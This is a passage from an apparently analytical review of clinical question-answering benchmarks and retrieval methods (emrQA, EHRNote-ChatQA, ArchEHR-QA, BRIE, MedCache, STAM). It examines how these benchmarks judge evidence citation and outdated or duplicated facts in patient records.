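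In another example, the question is why a patient with high blood pressure was prescribed HCTZ (hydrochlorothiazide). emrQA's line answers this because it begins by mentioning control of hypertension, but it ends with "pt was given HCTZ and lopressor which sufficiently", and the next words in the note are "controlled his BP". The line would therefore be poor evidence for whether the treatment worked, which is close to the question that Pampari and colleagues used to argue for lines. A reader would also need the note's next sentence, which says that the patient went home on HCTZ and atenolol, to learn that lopressor was no longer among his blood-pressure drugs.

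Pampari and colleagues acknowledge in their documentation that a line may not match a sentence. They tried sentence-splitting software, but it did even worse on the ungrammatical notes. Yue and colleagues also tried to repair the answers with such tools and their own rules, but found it very hard to get spans that were both concise and complete.

Lanz and Pecina (2024) report in *Paragraph Retrieval for Enhanced Question Answering in Clinical Documents* that the makers of emrQA called the audit biased because it used only two of the dataset's five subsets. This is a weak defense of the medication lines, since those two subsets make up 80% of emrQA by Yue and colleagues' count. But it matters for longitudinal evidence, because the audit's quality scores do not cover the heart disease subset, the only one with lines that come from several dated notes.

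Yue and colleagues' experts judged how well each line answered its question. Reading the lines in this way can show that they leave out words, include irrelevant ones or lack a date. Only an experiment with readers could show whether the lines help clinicians notice errors, since even an incomplete line might help and clinicians might not read a complete one. The experts did not use the lines to make decisions about patients, and the team did not compare the experts with people who saw only a short answer.

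### Why high scores on emrQA can mislead

Because the program builds the question and the evidence from the same annotation, the two usually share words. Yue and colleagues found that the answer contained the question's key phrase in 96% of the sampled medication pairs and all of the sampled relations pairs. A model can therefore often find the answer line by matching words.

Matching words is least reliable when a later entry uses different terms, as the August note does in the lisinopril example. A dataset in which the evidence nearly always repeats the question's wording has few such cases for a system to learn from, and a high score on it does little to show that the system would find the August note.

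The broken lines also distort the scores because a model trained on emrQA can learn where its lines tend to begin and end, and get credit for reproducing the breaks. Lanz and Pecina trained ClinicalBERT, a language model adapted to hospital notes, on the same two subsets. Its exact match on medications was 31.1%, above the 26% for the human answers. The human figure comes from only 50 questions, so the difference could be chance, and it doesn't show that the model picks better evidence than the experts did.

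Yue and colleagues tested how well performance on emrQA transfers by having medical experts write 50 new questions about notes from MIMIC-III. A version of the DrQA reader that had an F1 of 94.9 on emrQA's relations subset scored 53.3 on the new questions, and 35.4 on the 17 whose meaning differed from anything in emrQA.

### From lines to spans and sentences

Later work on emrQA moved even further from longitudinal evidence. Yue and colleagues defined the task as extracting one continuous span from one patient's note, and removed answers longer than 20 tokens. The remaining answers average about 10 tokens, compared with 18.7 for the evidence in the original dataset. The single-span definition suited the standard models of the time, which marked one start and one end point, but it prevents a system from returning a drug's dose from one part of the note and a record that the drug was stopped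 from another.

Lanz and Pecina kept these restrictions but experimented with larger units for retrieval. Their system divides a note into paragraphs, looks for an answer in each and returns the answer with the highest confidence. They avoided splitting evidence lines, and one of their methods also groups lines into complete sentences before forming paragraphs, so the model can read the words that a broken line omits. But if several paragraphs contain valid answers, the evaluation still uses only one.

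In *Extractive Clinical Question-Answering With Multianswer and Multifocus Questions*, Moon, He and colleagues (2023) criticize this "one answer per document" approach as unrealistic. They used annotations of 505 discharge summaries to build RxWhyQA, a set of 96,939 questions about why patients received particular drugs. Of the answerable questions, 25% require several answers. The answers are short phrases, such as "pain" for a question about morphine, and the dataset gives the position of each one in the note.

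Moon and colleagues used those positions to measure how far a drug was from the reason for it. The two appeared in the same sentence in 72% of cases and in the same or an adjacent sentence in 90%. A system that showed only the sentence naming the drug would therefore omit the reason in 28% of cases. Adding the neighboring sentences would reduce the omissions to about 10% but give users more to read. The study measured distances between drugs and reasons within single discharge summaries, so its results don't show how far apart a prescription and its later cancellation are likely to be.

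More recent datasets, such as Soni and Demner-Fushman's ArchEHR-QA, use sentences as the unit of evidence. The 2026 ArchEHR-QA competition asks systems for the smallest set of sentences that supports the answer (*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). Numbered sentences avoid emrQA's arbitrary line breaks, but an excerpt from one note cannot show what changed at a later visit. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with questions that draw on several discharge summaries from the same patient.

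## Tests of whether models can point to the evidence for their answers

EHRNote-ChatQA tests whether a model that answers a clinical question can also find the source of the answer in the patient's record. The ArchEHR-QA competitions of 2025 and 2026 test a similar ability on shorter texts, with single sentences as the evidence. The two strongest models in EHRNote-ChatQA answer about 98% of the clinical questions correctly but choose the wrong source for 7% to 12% of them. Part of that gap comes from how researchers define the right evidence.

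### Naming the source across several hospital stays

Kim and colleagues published EHRNote-ChatQA in June 2026. It covers 967 patients from MIMIC-IV, each with one to five discharge summaries. Every patient has a conversation with an average of about eight clinical questions, each followed by a question about the source. The dataset contains 8,036 questions of each type.

Four medical experts wrote conversations that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro used as examples when it drafted new ones for each patient. Many questions build on earlier ones. A conversation might start with the symptoms that led to an admission and go on to what doctors found when they investigated them. Eleven physicians and a nurse then reviewed the drafts, corrected errors and deleted 33 of the 1,000 conversations.

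Both kinds of question are multiple choice, with five options. For a source question, each option is a set of note sections, such as the discharge medications in the patient's second summary. The correct option is the smallest set that fully supports the answer. The wrong options fail in one of four ways:

- None of the sections is relevant.
- The sections support only part of the answer.
- Some of the sections are partly relevant and the others are irrelevant.
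- The set has all the correct sections plus some irrelevant ones.

Kim and colleagues gave 24 models the full set of summaries for each patient. The table shows the two strongest models, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) and a small open-weight model.

| Model | Clinical answer right | Source right | Both right | Whole conversation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.28% | 88.38% | 87.39% | 38.47% |
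| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.91% | 93.22% | 91.69% | 52.12% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 95.87% | 78.99% | 76.54% | 17.37% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 83.01% | 44.80% | 37.54% | 0.21% |

Across all 24 models, accuracy was 22.0 percentage points lower on sources than on clinical answers. The gap was much smaller for the strongest models, at 9.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.7 for Gemini 3 Flash. MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted to medicine with extra training, scored lower on both answers and sources than the general-purpose Gemma 3 model of the same size.

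The table also shows that GPT-5.4 gave the right answer but chose the wrong source for 10.9% of questions (98.28 minus 87.39). The score counts a source as wrong whether the model chose irrelevant sections or only added an unnecessary one to the right ones. A reader could not confirm the answer from irrelevant sections, but an unnecessary section would only add a little reading.

Cases where a model answers wrongly but chooses the right source matter more for catching errors. GPT-5.4 got about 138 clinical questions wrong and chose the right source for about 80 of them (58%). Gemini 3 Flash got about 168 wrong and chose the right source for about 123 (73%). Guessing the source from five options would be right 20% of the time. In these cases, a reader who opened the cited section would find the text that supports the correct answer. Checking citations may therefore let readers catch more than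 half of a strong model's wrong answers, if they read the whole section and notice the discrepancy.

The last column shows that even the best model got every answer and source right in only about half of the conversations, because small error rates add up over an average of 8.3 pairs of questions per conversation. If Gemini 3 Flash's errors were spread independently, it would get about 0.9169^8.3, or 49%, of conversations entirely right. The same calculation gives 33% for GPT-5.4. Both models did slightly better than these estimates.

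Errors cluster to some extent. Averaged over the models, accuracy on a clinical question was 83.3% after a correct answer and 74.9% after a wrong one. Kim and colleagues conclude that mistakes carry over, and they designed the wrong options so that one error could lead to the next. But some of the difference may arise because some patients' records are harder than others.

The task was also harder when patients had more summaries. Average accuracy was 8.9 points lower on answers and 5.5 points lower on sources for patients with five summaries than for patients with one. This is relevant to longitudinal evidence because in 724 of the 767 conversations about patients with several summaries, the correct sources came from at least two of them. That count is for whole conversations, so a single question may still need only one summary.

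### How far the EHRNote-ChatQA scores can be trusted

The multiple-choice task is easier than the one a deployed system faces because the right source is always among the options. To check the effect of this format, Kim and colleagues had 23 models answer in free text on 200 of the conversations, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Multiple-choice and free-text scores correlated strongly (0.95 for answers and 0.93 for sources), so models that do well in one format tend to do well in the other. All the models could still score lower when they have to find the source without options.

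A note section is also a coarse unit of evidence. "Brief Hospital Course", one of the section headings in the benchmark, covers the whole stay. A model can get full credit for choosing it without showing which sentence contains a dose or whether a later sentence in the same section changes it.

The answer key also has errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the options, and reviewers revised 425 of the correct source options (5.3%) but only 101 of the correct clinical answers (1.3%), so it too was less reliable on sources than on answers. Only one expert reviewed each conversation, and the number of errors they missed is unknown. Gemini 3 Flash chose the wrong source for 6.8% of questions, so a few remaining errors in the key could account for much of its apparent failure rate. It may also have had an advantage because a model from the same family drafted the options.

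All the notes come from one Boston hospital, and the benchmark has no progress notes, nursing notes or medication tables. Developers have released stronger models since Kim and colleagues ran their tests. Scores for clinical answers were already close to 98%, so any improvement would show up mostly in the source scores.

### Selecting sentences from a single note

In ArchEHR-QA, the evidence consists of sentences, which are easier to check than sections. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) describes the first competition, which attracted 29 teams. Their systems received a patient's question, a clinician's shorter version of it and an excerpt from a hospital note with numbered sentences, and had to write an answer that cited the supporting sentences.

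The excerpts in the 100 test cases average 26.0 sentences. On average, annotators labeled 6.6 of these essential (the answer must cite them), 5.5 supplementary (the answer may cite them) and 13.9 not relevant. The "strict" score counts only the essential sentences as correct, and the "lenient" score also counts the supplementary ones.

In one of the organizers' examples, a patient asks whether medication could have cleared a blocked bile duct without ERCP, a procedure in which doctors reach the duct through an endoscope. The note excerpt has eight sentences:

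| Sentence | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctors placed a stent in the bile duct to drain a blockage of stones and sludge | Essential |
| 2 | They did not remove the stones because of a blood-clotting problem | Supplementary |
| 3 | Pus drained from the duct, and they recommended at least a week of Zosyn, an antibiotic | Not relevant |
| 4 | They stopped another antibiotic | Not relevant |
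| 5 | The patient returned for a second ERCP because liver tests were getting worse | Essential |
| 6 | Sludge and stones had blocked the stent | Essential |
| 7 | Doctors removed the stones and the stent | Essential |
| 8 | A final scan was clear | Supplementary |

The organizers' sample system answer cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8. Two of these are essential, and the answer omits two other essential sentences, so its strict precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. Under lenient scoring, three of its four citations are among the six acceptable sentences, which gives an F1 of 0.60.

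The answer omits sentences 5 and 6, the ones that record how the patient's condition changed, so a reader would not learn that the first stent failed. It also cites sentence 3 for the claim that Zosyn was not enough to flush out the stones. Sentence 3 contains no such claim, and the patient had asked about a different drug. The F1 score penalizes the answer for citing sentence 3, but not for misdescribing it.

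Team LAMAR had the best strict F1 in 2025, 58.8, with a precision of 49.6 and a recall of 72.0. The organizers' baseline was an open-weight Llama model with a simple instruction to cite sentences. Most of the sentences it cited were essential (a precision of 65.3), but it left out two-thirds of the essential sentences (a recall of 32.8).

In 2026 the organizers of ArchEHR-QA scored the task's four stages separately. Two of the stages test evidence. In identification, systems look for the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer. In alignment, they link a clinician's answer, rather than their own, to the note. *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Irankhah and Fodeh, 2026) gives the limits for the other two stages as 15 words for the rewritten question and 75 for the answer.

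*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2026 Shared Task* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) reports 198 submissions from 43 teams. Systems improved most over the baseline on the two evidence tasks. The leading scores below come from *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026), which describes Neural1.5, the system that came first in evidence identification.

| Team | Identification: precision | Identification: recall | Identification: strict F1 | Alignment: F1 |
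|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural1.5 | 60.2 | 67.6 | 63.7 | 78.6 |
| OptiMed | 56.7 | 71.3 | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| UIC-AIHealth4All | 59.3 | 67.0 | 62.9 | 79.8 |
| Yale-DM-Lab | 52.3 | 75.7 | 61.9 | 80.4 |

Two other teams, BIT.UA-AAUBS and WisPerMed, led in alignment with F1 scores of 81.5 and 81.3, although they ranked 10th and 12th in identification. Alignment is probably easier because the system is given the answer and only has to find where each statement came from. In identification, it also has to predict which facts a clinician would consider necessary. The tasks had different test sets (147 cases for alignment and 47 for identification), which may account for some of the difference. Even the top alignment system missed about a quarter of the clinicians' links.

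### Selecting evidence first or answering first

Of the 24 teams that described their systems in 2025, 20 selected evidence before they generated an answer, according to Soni and colleagues. Neural1.5 also works in this order:

1. GPT-4.1 writes reasons why a sentence is or is not essential. These serve as worked examples for the next step.
2. The model reads all the sentences in the excerpt, rates the relevance of each from 0 to 10 and marks the essential ones.
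3. It repeats step 2 five times, and the system keeps the sentences that it marked at least three times.
4. The model writes five candidate answers from those sentences, then combines the claims that the candidates share into one answer.

Majeedi and colleagues got their final instructions from an optimization program, which tried different instructions and examples on the 20 development cases and kept those that gave the best F1.

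*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* describes the opposite order, which a team at the University of Illinois Chicago used with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

1. The model reads the whole excerpt and writes one or more candidate answers with citations.
2. It goes through the excerpt again with the candidates alongside and labels each sentence. A sentence is essential only if the candidate answers would lack support without it.
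3. It writes the final answer from the essential sentences, with the option of using supplementary ones. Software checks the length and the citations, and sends the answer back for correction up to five times.

The Chicago team reasoned that judging which sentences an existing answer relies on is easier than judging relevance in the abstract. That is plausible, but the results don't establish it, because the two systems used different models and instructions and their F1 scores differ by 0.8 points. If the 47 test cases have as many essential sentences as the earlier ones, about 310 in all, the difference in recall is two sentences.

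In the clearest comparison from the Chicago results, the team combined seven versions of its system by voting, keeping sentences that at least four versions marked as essential. This raised F1 to 62.90, from 59.69 for its best single submission. The team concludes that answering first helped, but notes that it could not isolate individual factors because the number of candidates and the amount of reasoning varied between runs. Majeedi and colleagues compare their system with those of other teams, which doesn't isolate the effect of order either.

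The two orders can fail in different ways when a fact has changed. Suppose the Chicago system read the lisinopril record from the earlier example and all its candidate answers were "20 mg". The August note that stopped the drug would not be essential under the system's definition, because "20 mg" is fully supported without it. The system could correct itself only if at least one candidate took the August note into account. A system that selects evidence first has no draft answer to influence its selection, so it is more likely to keep the August note. But if it drops the note, the model that writes the answer never receives it.

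### The smallest set of sentences or enough context

Both benchmarks give higher scores for a minimal set of evidence, which stops systems from scoring well by returning the whole note. But this scoring can also penalize systems for including useful context.

In the 2026 scores, Neural1.5's precision was 60.2% when only essential sentences counted as correct and 77.8% when supplementary ones counted too. So annotators thought about 44% of the sentences that strict scoring treated as mistakes could help support the answer. Showing all the supplementary sentences as well as the essential ones would nearly double the evidence, but it would still be less than half of an average excerpt.

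F1 also gives equal weight to precision and recall, although an unnecessary sentence costs the reader a few seconds and a missing one can hide an error. A variant called F2 gives recall more weight:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

By this measure, Yale-DM-Lab would have the highest score of the six leading teams, at 69.5, followed by OptiMed at 67.8. Neural1.5 would fall from first to fourth, at 66.0. The best system for a hospital could therefore depend on the choice of scoring measure. The exact weight F2 gives to recall is arbitrary, but some extra weight seems justified when the purpose is to let a clinician catch mistakes.

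Minimal sets also cause a problem when facts change. In the version of the lisinopril record with a copied medication list, the smallest set that supports the answer "none" is the August note. A system that also showed the conflicting September note, which a doctor would need to see, could lose points for precision. To avoid this, a benchmark would need to label entries that conflict with the answer separately and give credit for showing them.

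ArchEHR-QA's supplementary label is a partial solution. In the 2026 lenient results, supplementary sentences count as correct when a system selects them, but recall is the same as under strict scoring. A system can therefore add context without a penalty, but that context cannot make up for a missing essential sentence. EHRNote-ChatQA has no such middle category, so selecting one extra section along with the correct ones counts as a wrong answer.

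### What human reviewers found

Citation scores show which sentences a system pointed to, but people have to read the answers to judge whether the text makes good use of them. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected answers from 28 systems to questions about 100 hospital stays. Three medical students judged each of the 2,800 answers on three criteria:

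| Criterion | Judgments |
|---|---|
| Does it answer the question? | Yes 45.5%, partially 31.4%, no 23.1% |
| Does it use evidence from the note? | Yes 82.6%, no 10.0%, the evidence refutes a statement 7.3% |
| Does it use general medical knowledge? | Yes 27.3%, no 68.9%, the knowledge is wrong or contradictory 3.8% |

The systems were much better at drawing on the note than at answering the question. However, an answer could get a "yes" for evidence if the note supported just one of its statements, so the share of answers in which the note supported every statement must be lower than 82.6%.

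The students often disagreed. When judging evidence, all three chose the same label for 66.0% of answers, and their agreement beyond chance was low (kappa 0.22). This makes the rate of serious errors uncertain. In 3.6% of answers, at least two of the three students found a statement that the evidence refuted. When Soni and Demner-Fushman instead used a statistical model that estimates each student's reliability, the figure was 14.0%. The systems dated from 2025 or earlier, and current models may make fewer such errors.

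One of the worst answers concerned an 88-year-old woman who received antibiotics in the hospital. According to her note, a chest X-ray showed she was developing pneumonia. The system answered that there was no information about why she needed the drugs, and cited sentence 1, which is only the heading "Discharge Instructions". A reader who checked that citation would see at once that something was wrong.

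The clinician's reference answer to the same question has a smaller citation error. It cites sentence 6 for the X-ray finding, which is in sentence 5. A system that correctly linked the statement to sentence 5 would lose credit if the scorers used the clinician's citation as the answer key.

Soni and Demner-Fushman also examined whether automatic scores rank the systems in the same order as the students did. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For the use of evidence, citation F1 had a tau of 0.33 to 0.39, depending on how they combined the students' judgments. Citation recall had a similar tau, but precision had one of only 0.11 to 0.16. This fits the argument for giving recall more weight, since the students' rankings were only weakly related to how many unnecessary sentences a system cited.

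A measure of how closely the answer's wording matched the essential note sentences did better than any of the citation scores, with a tau of 0.55 to 0.66. But the same measure correlated negatively (about -0.4) with whether the answer addressed the question, meaning that systems that stayed close to the notes' wording tended to be worse at answering what patients had asked.

The results of the 2025 competition suggest the same thing. The organizers initially compared the text of each answer with the questions and essential note sentences, and a team called DMIS Lab ranked first. When they compared the text with answers written by clinicians instead and corrected the sentence labels, DMIS Lab fell to 19th. Its F1 for evidence dropped only from 58.6 to 52.8, but its score for answer text fell from 48.8 to 15.4. The words of the note may be good evidence without being a good answer, at least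 for patients. Clinicians are used to reading notes and might judge such answers differently.

### Whether a citation shows what the model used

A citation gives the reader a place to check an answer, but it may not show which parts of the record the model relied on. These benchmarks don't measure that reliance. In EHRNote-ChatQA, the model gets the source question after it has answered, and the correct option depends on what the notes contain, not on how the model reached its answer.

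In the ArchEHR-QA alignment task, systems find sources for answers that clinicians wrote, and the best reach an F1 above 80. A model can therefore produce mostly accurate citations for text it did not write. It could do the same for its own answer even if it had based that answer on something else, so accurate citations don't show how a model reached its answer.

Soni and Demner-Fushman note that nearly all of the 28 systems in their evaluation selected evidence and attached citations before writing the final text, so citation F1 mostly measures the selection step. A system can choose the right sentences and still write something they don't support. In an error analysis of model answers in *A Dataset for Grounded Question Answering from Electronic Health Records*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) found one that correctly linked antibiotics to pneumonia but invented the reason, claiming that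 a chest X-ray had shown low oxygen levels, which X-rays do not measure.

Both 2026 systems described above instruct the model to consider whether an answer would lose its support if a sentence were missing, but the sentence stays in the record. A more direct test would be to delete the cited sentence, run the model again and check whether the answer changes. The result could still be hard to interpret with real records, because the model might find the same information, such as a dose, in another note.

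Some designs avoid part of the problem by limiting what the model can use. Neural1.5 writes its answer from the sentences it has selected, so any information it takes from the note must come from them. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, restrict the model further. Their system extracts relevant sentences, has a language model draft a template for the answer, and inserts the sentences into it word for word, so the reader can be sure where the inserted text came from. But the system's strict precision was only 34.3 and its recall 66.4, so it inserted many unnecessary sentences and missed a third of the essential ones.

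A doctor may be able to check whether an answer is right without knowing how the model arrived at it, because an accurate citation found afterward can still show that the answer is supported. The risk is that a search for support tends to find text that agrees with the answer, such as the May medication list when the draft answer is "20 mg".

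## Tests of whether systems find the latest state of a changing fact

A system that cites the May medication list for a patient who stopped lisinopril in August gives an answer that is supported by the record but out of date. Several studies published between August and October 2026 tested how well systems avoid this mistake. In one, outdated evidence was the most common error for seven of eight systems. In another, a system built to mark old facts as superseded recognized only about half of the changes.

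### Old facts under new dates

Much of the text in patient records is repeated. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined 104 million notes on nearly two million patients of the Penn Medicine health system. It counted a word as a duplicate if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates. Slightly more than half of the duplicates came from earlier text by the same author, and the rest came from text by someone else.

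The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Part of this rise may come from the method, because the collection began in 2015 and its first notes had few earlier notes to match. But *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* found a similar trend in outpatient notes, where median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018. Some of this repetition comes from templates, which supplied 55.9% of the text in the 2018 outpatient notes, while copying supplied 14.7%.

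Copied text is often inaccurate. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, compared the copied parts of 173 intensive care notes with orders, test results and records of the drugs given. They found 521 errors, and 86% of the notes had at least one. Most were omissions, but 58 were temporal errors, in which a copied statement no longer described the patient. One note contained a copied statement that a measure of blood oxygen had "improved today" and that the team was stopping dobutamine, a drug that supports the heart. The measure had since fallen, and the team had restarted the drug.

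Temporal errors were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text (a rank correlation of 0.22). One reviewer made all the judgments and checked only copied text, so the study doesn't show how accurate typed text was.

The date of a note shows when someone wrote or pasted a statement, which may be long after the statement was true. A discharge summary also mixes events from the hospital stay with events from years before. In *CliniCIRCA*, Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort the events in discharge summaries into four groups: those with a written date, those with a date it could estimate, those from before the admission, and those it could not place. In 52 summaries, reviewers corrected 629 of 15,891 events (4.0%). Models can therefore do much of this sorting within one summary. However, "before the admission" may be the most precise label available, and it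 doesn't show which of two old doses came later.

Medication lists go out of date too. According to *Medication errors in primary health care records*, a Swedish study, only 16% of the lists in primary care records matched what patients were taking. Lists averaged 3.8 errors, most often a wrong dose. In a trial at six clinics, described in *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting*, fewer than 8% of patients had a list without discrepancies, whether or not their clinic used the reconciliation software.

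Some of these errors occur because nobody added a drug to the list, and others because nobody removed one. *Medication-Related Problems in Liver Transplant Recipients in the Outpatient Setting* reports that at a Dutch clinic, 60.4% of the discrepancies were missing drugs and 24.0% were drugs that the chart wrongly showed as active, as in the lisinopril example. Drugs wrongly listed as active may make up a larger share of the discrepancies between institutions. *CancelRx case study* cites research in which discontinued drugs accounted for 41% of the differences between clinic and pharmacy lists.

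### Why repetition crowds out change

Retrieval systems typically score each passage separately, so they give copies of a passage nearly the same score and tend to select them together. Suppose clinicians have pasted "Lisinopril 20 mg daily" into twelve notes, and the system passes ten passages to the model. Each copy matches a question about the lisinopril dose better than "Stop ACE inhibitor" in the August note does, so the copies take all ten places and the model never receives the August note.

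One remedy is maximal marginal relevance, which lowers a passage's score if it resembles something the system has already selected:

Score = λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to a selected passage)

Suppose λ is 0.5, the copies have a similarity of 0.9 to the question, and the August note has a similarity of 0.6 to the question and 0.5 to the copies. After the system selects one copy, the next copy scores 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.05. The August note scores 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the system selects it second.

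But this method could hide other changes. "Lisinopril 10 mg daily" and "Lisinopril 20 mg daily" are almost identical as text, so selecting one lowers the score of the other, even though the doctor needs to see the difference.

### Spreading the search over time

In *Temporal Evidence Allocation for Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval*, Sahoo, Bharti and Sasidharan (2026) propose dividing the available places for retrieved evidence among periods of the patient's history. They work with cancer records, in which many reports repeat the diagnosis but a recurrence or a change of treatment may appear only once.

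Their main study used the records of 20 patients with lung or prostate cancer. For each patient, the system ran 13 searches on subjects such as chemotherapy and pathology. The searches returned "units", each a single fact from a note or an entry from structured data. A language model then tried to date 11 milestones, including confirmation of the diagnosis, the start and end of up to three courses of treatment, and up to three recurrences or progressions.

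| How the system selected evidence | Units per search | Share of milestones given a date |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 units most similar to the query | 50 | 0.388 |
| Up to 15 units from each three-month window | 496 | 0.538 |
| More units from windows that contain more | 965 | 0.553 |

Sahoo and colleagues call the last column "milestone slot recall", but it measures how many milestones received a date, whether or not the date was right. They had no expert timelines to compare with. A perfect system might score below 1, because some patients never have a third course of treatment or a recurrence.

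The windowed search also returned about ten times as much evidence as the ordinary one, so the spread over time may not be the only reason for the improvement from 0.388 to 0.538. Nearly doubling that larger amount of evidence added only 0.015.

A pilot with five patients compared five ways, including maximal marginal relevance, of selecting 50, 100 or 200 units of evidence. With 50 units, dividing them evenly over time covered 95.2% of the periods that had any records, compared with 47.6% for ordinary similarity ranking. But ordinary ranking dated the most milestones with 50 units, and no method was consistently best with 100 or 200. The pilot was too small to rule out a benefit, since its best and worst results were 16 and 12 of the 55 milestones (29.1% and 21.8%).

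A system that covers more periods must also pick the right entries from each one. A three-month window around August could contain hundreds of entries, and the system would have to recognize that the one about an ACE inhibitor matters.

### How far back the evidence lies

Cahoon and colleagues built BRIE (Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs), which tests retrieval from much longer records than most earlier datasets. Using the admission note as a guide, a language model wrote questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, but the answers had to come entirely from earlier notes. Physicians reviewed 675 questions, and 508 met the criteria for inclusion.

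Cahoon and colleagues measure how far back a system has to search by counting the tokens between the time of the question and the earliest fact needed for the answer. If a fact appears several times, they use only its latest mention. Otherwise, a diagnosis from ten years ago would seem hard to find even if someone had copied it into last week's note. The median distance is 38,000 tokens, but for 63 questions it is more than 180,000. Because distance is measured in tokens rather than time, the same distance could cover a few weeks of intensive care or many years of clinic visits.

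Across nine models and five ways of supplying the notes, systems found between 28% and 78% of the facts in the reference answers. Questions were especially difficult when the answer required facts from several encounters or when the earliest fact lay more than 180,000 tokens back. The table shows how much recall fell in each case.

| Method | Change with several encounters | Change with distant facts |
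|---|---|---|
| Most recent notes, up to the model's limit | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Most recent notes, up to 180,000 tokens | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| Keyword retrieval | −0.14 | No significant drop |
| Dense retrieval | −0.13 | No significant drop |
| Agentic retrieval | −0.20 | No significant drop |

Retrieval therefore largely solves the problem of distance, but not the problem of putting together a history. When models read the most recent notes, their answers about disease progression were also less complete (recall of 0.67) than their answers about imaging (0.76).

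In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized a patient's history of pancreatitis and reported episodes in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out admissions in June and August 2022, when the patient's lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A doctor who checked the two reported episodes would find both in the record and see no sign that the later admissions pointed to another explanation.

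Some apparent omissions result from how responses are scored. For a sample of questions, Cahoon and colleagues wrote several valid answers, each based on a different reading of the question. Recall rose by 0.12 when they compared each response with the answer that matched it best.

BRIE is a better test of missing facts than of outdated ones, because recall does not fall when a system adds an old dose to an otherwise complete answer. The finding that 99.2% of stated facts were faithful to the chart doesn't show that those facts were current, since an old dose is also in the chart.

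### Errors from outdated values

In *MedCache*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at outdated facts more directly. Their benchmark, LEMMA-Bench, has 188 multiple-choice questions about 91 patients from MIMIC-IV, whose records span 5.8 years on average. They tested eight systems and sorted the errors into outdated evidence, missed evidence and fabrication. Outdated evidence was the most common type of error for seven of the eight systems.

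One question asked for a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The correct answer was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave 102.8 seconds, an earlier result from the same admission. A citation to that earlier result would have matched their incorrect answer.

Outdated evidence caused 57% of ClinicalAgents' errors, but that system was the most accurate of the eight and got 91.5% of the questions right. If the error counts cover all its wrong answers, about 5% of its answers were outdated. The same calculation gives 16% for a model that read the raw record and 27% for ordinary retrieval.

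Chan and colleagues then added up to 20 outdated laboratory values and 100 facts from unrelated specialties to the records, without changing the correct answers. Accuracy fell from 54.2% to 20.8% for ordinary retrieval and from 41.7% to 33.3% for a model given the full record. MedCache, their own system, stayed at 70.8%. It stores the period for which each fact is valid and uses these periods to work out the patient's state at the time of the question. The result is suggestive, but the test may have been very small, since all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/24. The researchers also added both kinds of distraction at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from the outdated values.

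When Chan and colleagues removed the part of MedCache that tracks validity, accuracy on the 46 questions that compare different times fell from 93.5% to 71.7%, a drop of about ten questions.

### Marking a fact as superseded

STAM (state-transition-aware memory) tries to identify changes as new entries arrive, before anyone asks a question. Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, describe a system with two stores, ACTIVE for facts that still apply and HISTORY for facts that have been superseded or resolved. It works as follows:

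1. A language model breaks each new entry into single statements, which the system calls memories.
2. The system links each new memory to related ones in ACTIVE. The links have types, such as "treatment for", "monitoring for" and "drug interaction".
3. It looks for older memories that the new one might affect, both by similarity and by following the links. The links can lead to a memory that shares few words with the new entry, such as a plan to monitor a drug that a doctor has just stopped.
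4. A language model decides whether each affected memory still applies. If not, the system moves it to HISTORY, records the reason and links it to the memory that replaced it, if there is one.
5. When a user asks a question, the system searches both stores. It then uses the similarity between the question and the memories it finds to decide whether to give the answering model only ACTIVE memories or some from HISTORY too.

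In the lisinopril example, the system should move "lisinopril 20 mg daily" to HISTORY after reading the August note, with the cough as the reason. It could then answer a question about the current dose from ACTIVE alone, but would need both stores to explain why the treatment changed. The copied list from September is harder to handle because the model in step 4 has to classify it as a new prescription or old text.

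Haghifam and colleagues tested how well STAM maintains the two stores on MedMemoryBench, a set of synthetic conversations between doctors and patients. They measured the share of superseded facts that STAM correctly matched with their replacements and how often it archived facts that still applied.

| Method | Superseded facts recognized | False archiving |
|---|---|---|
| STAM | 53.9% | 7.6% |
| STAM with similarity search only | 51.6% | 12.3% |
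| A fixed rule for replacing old facts | 28.6% | 17.6% |

STAM is much better than the fixed rule, but it still misses 46% of the changes. Each miss can leave an old fact in ACTIVE, where it looks current. False archiving could cause an answer about current medication to omit a drug that the patient still takes. The model that updates the stores has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better. But STAM might do worse on hospital notes, which probably contain more copied text than synthetic conversations.

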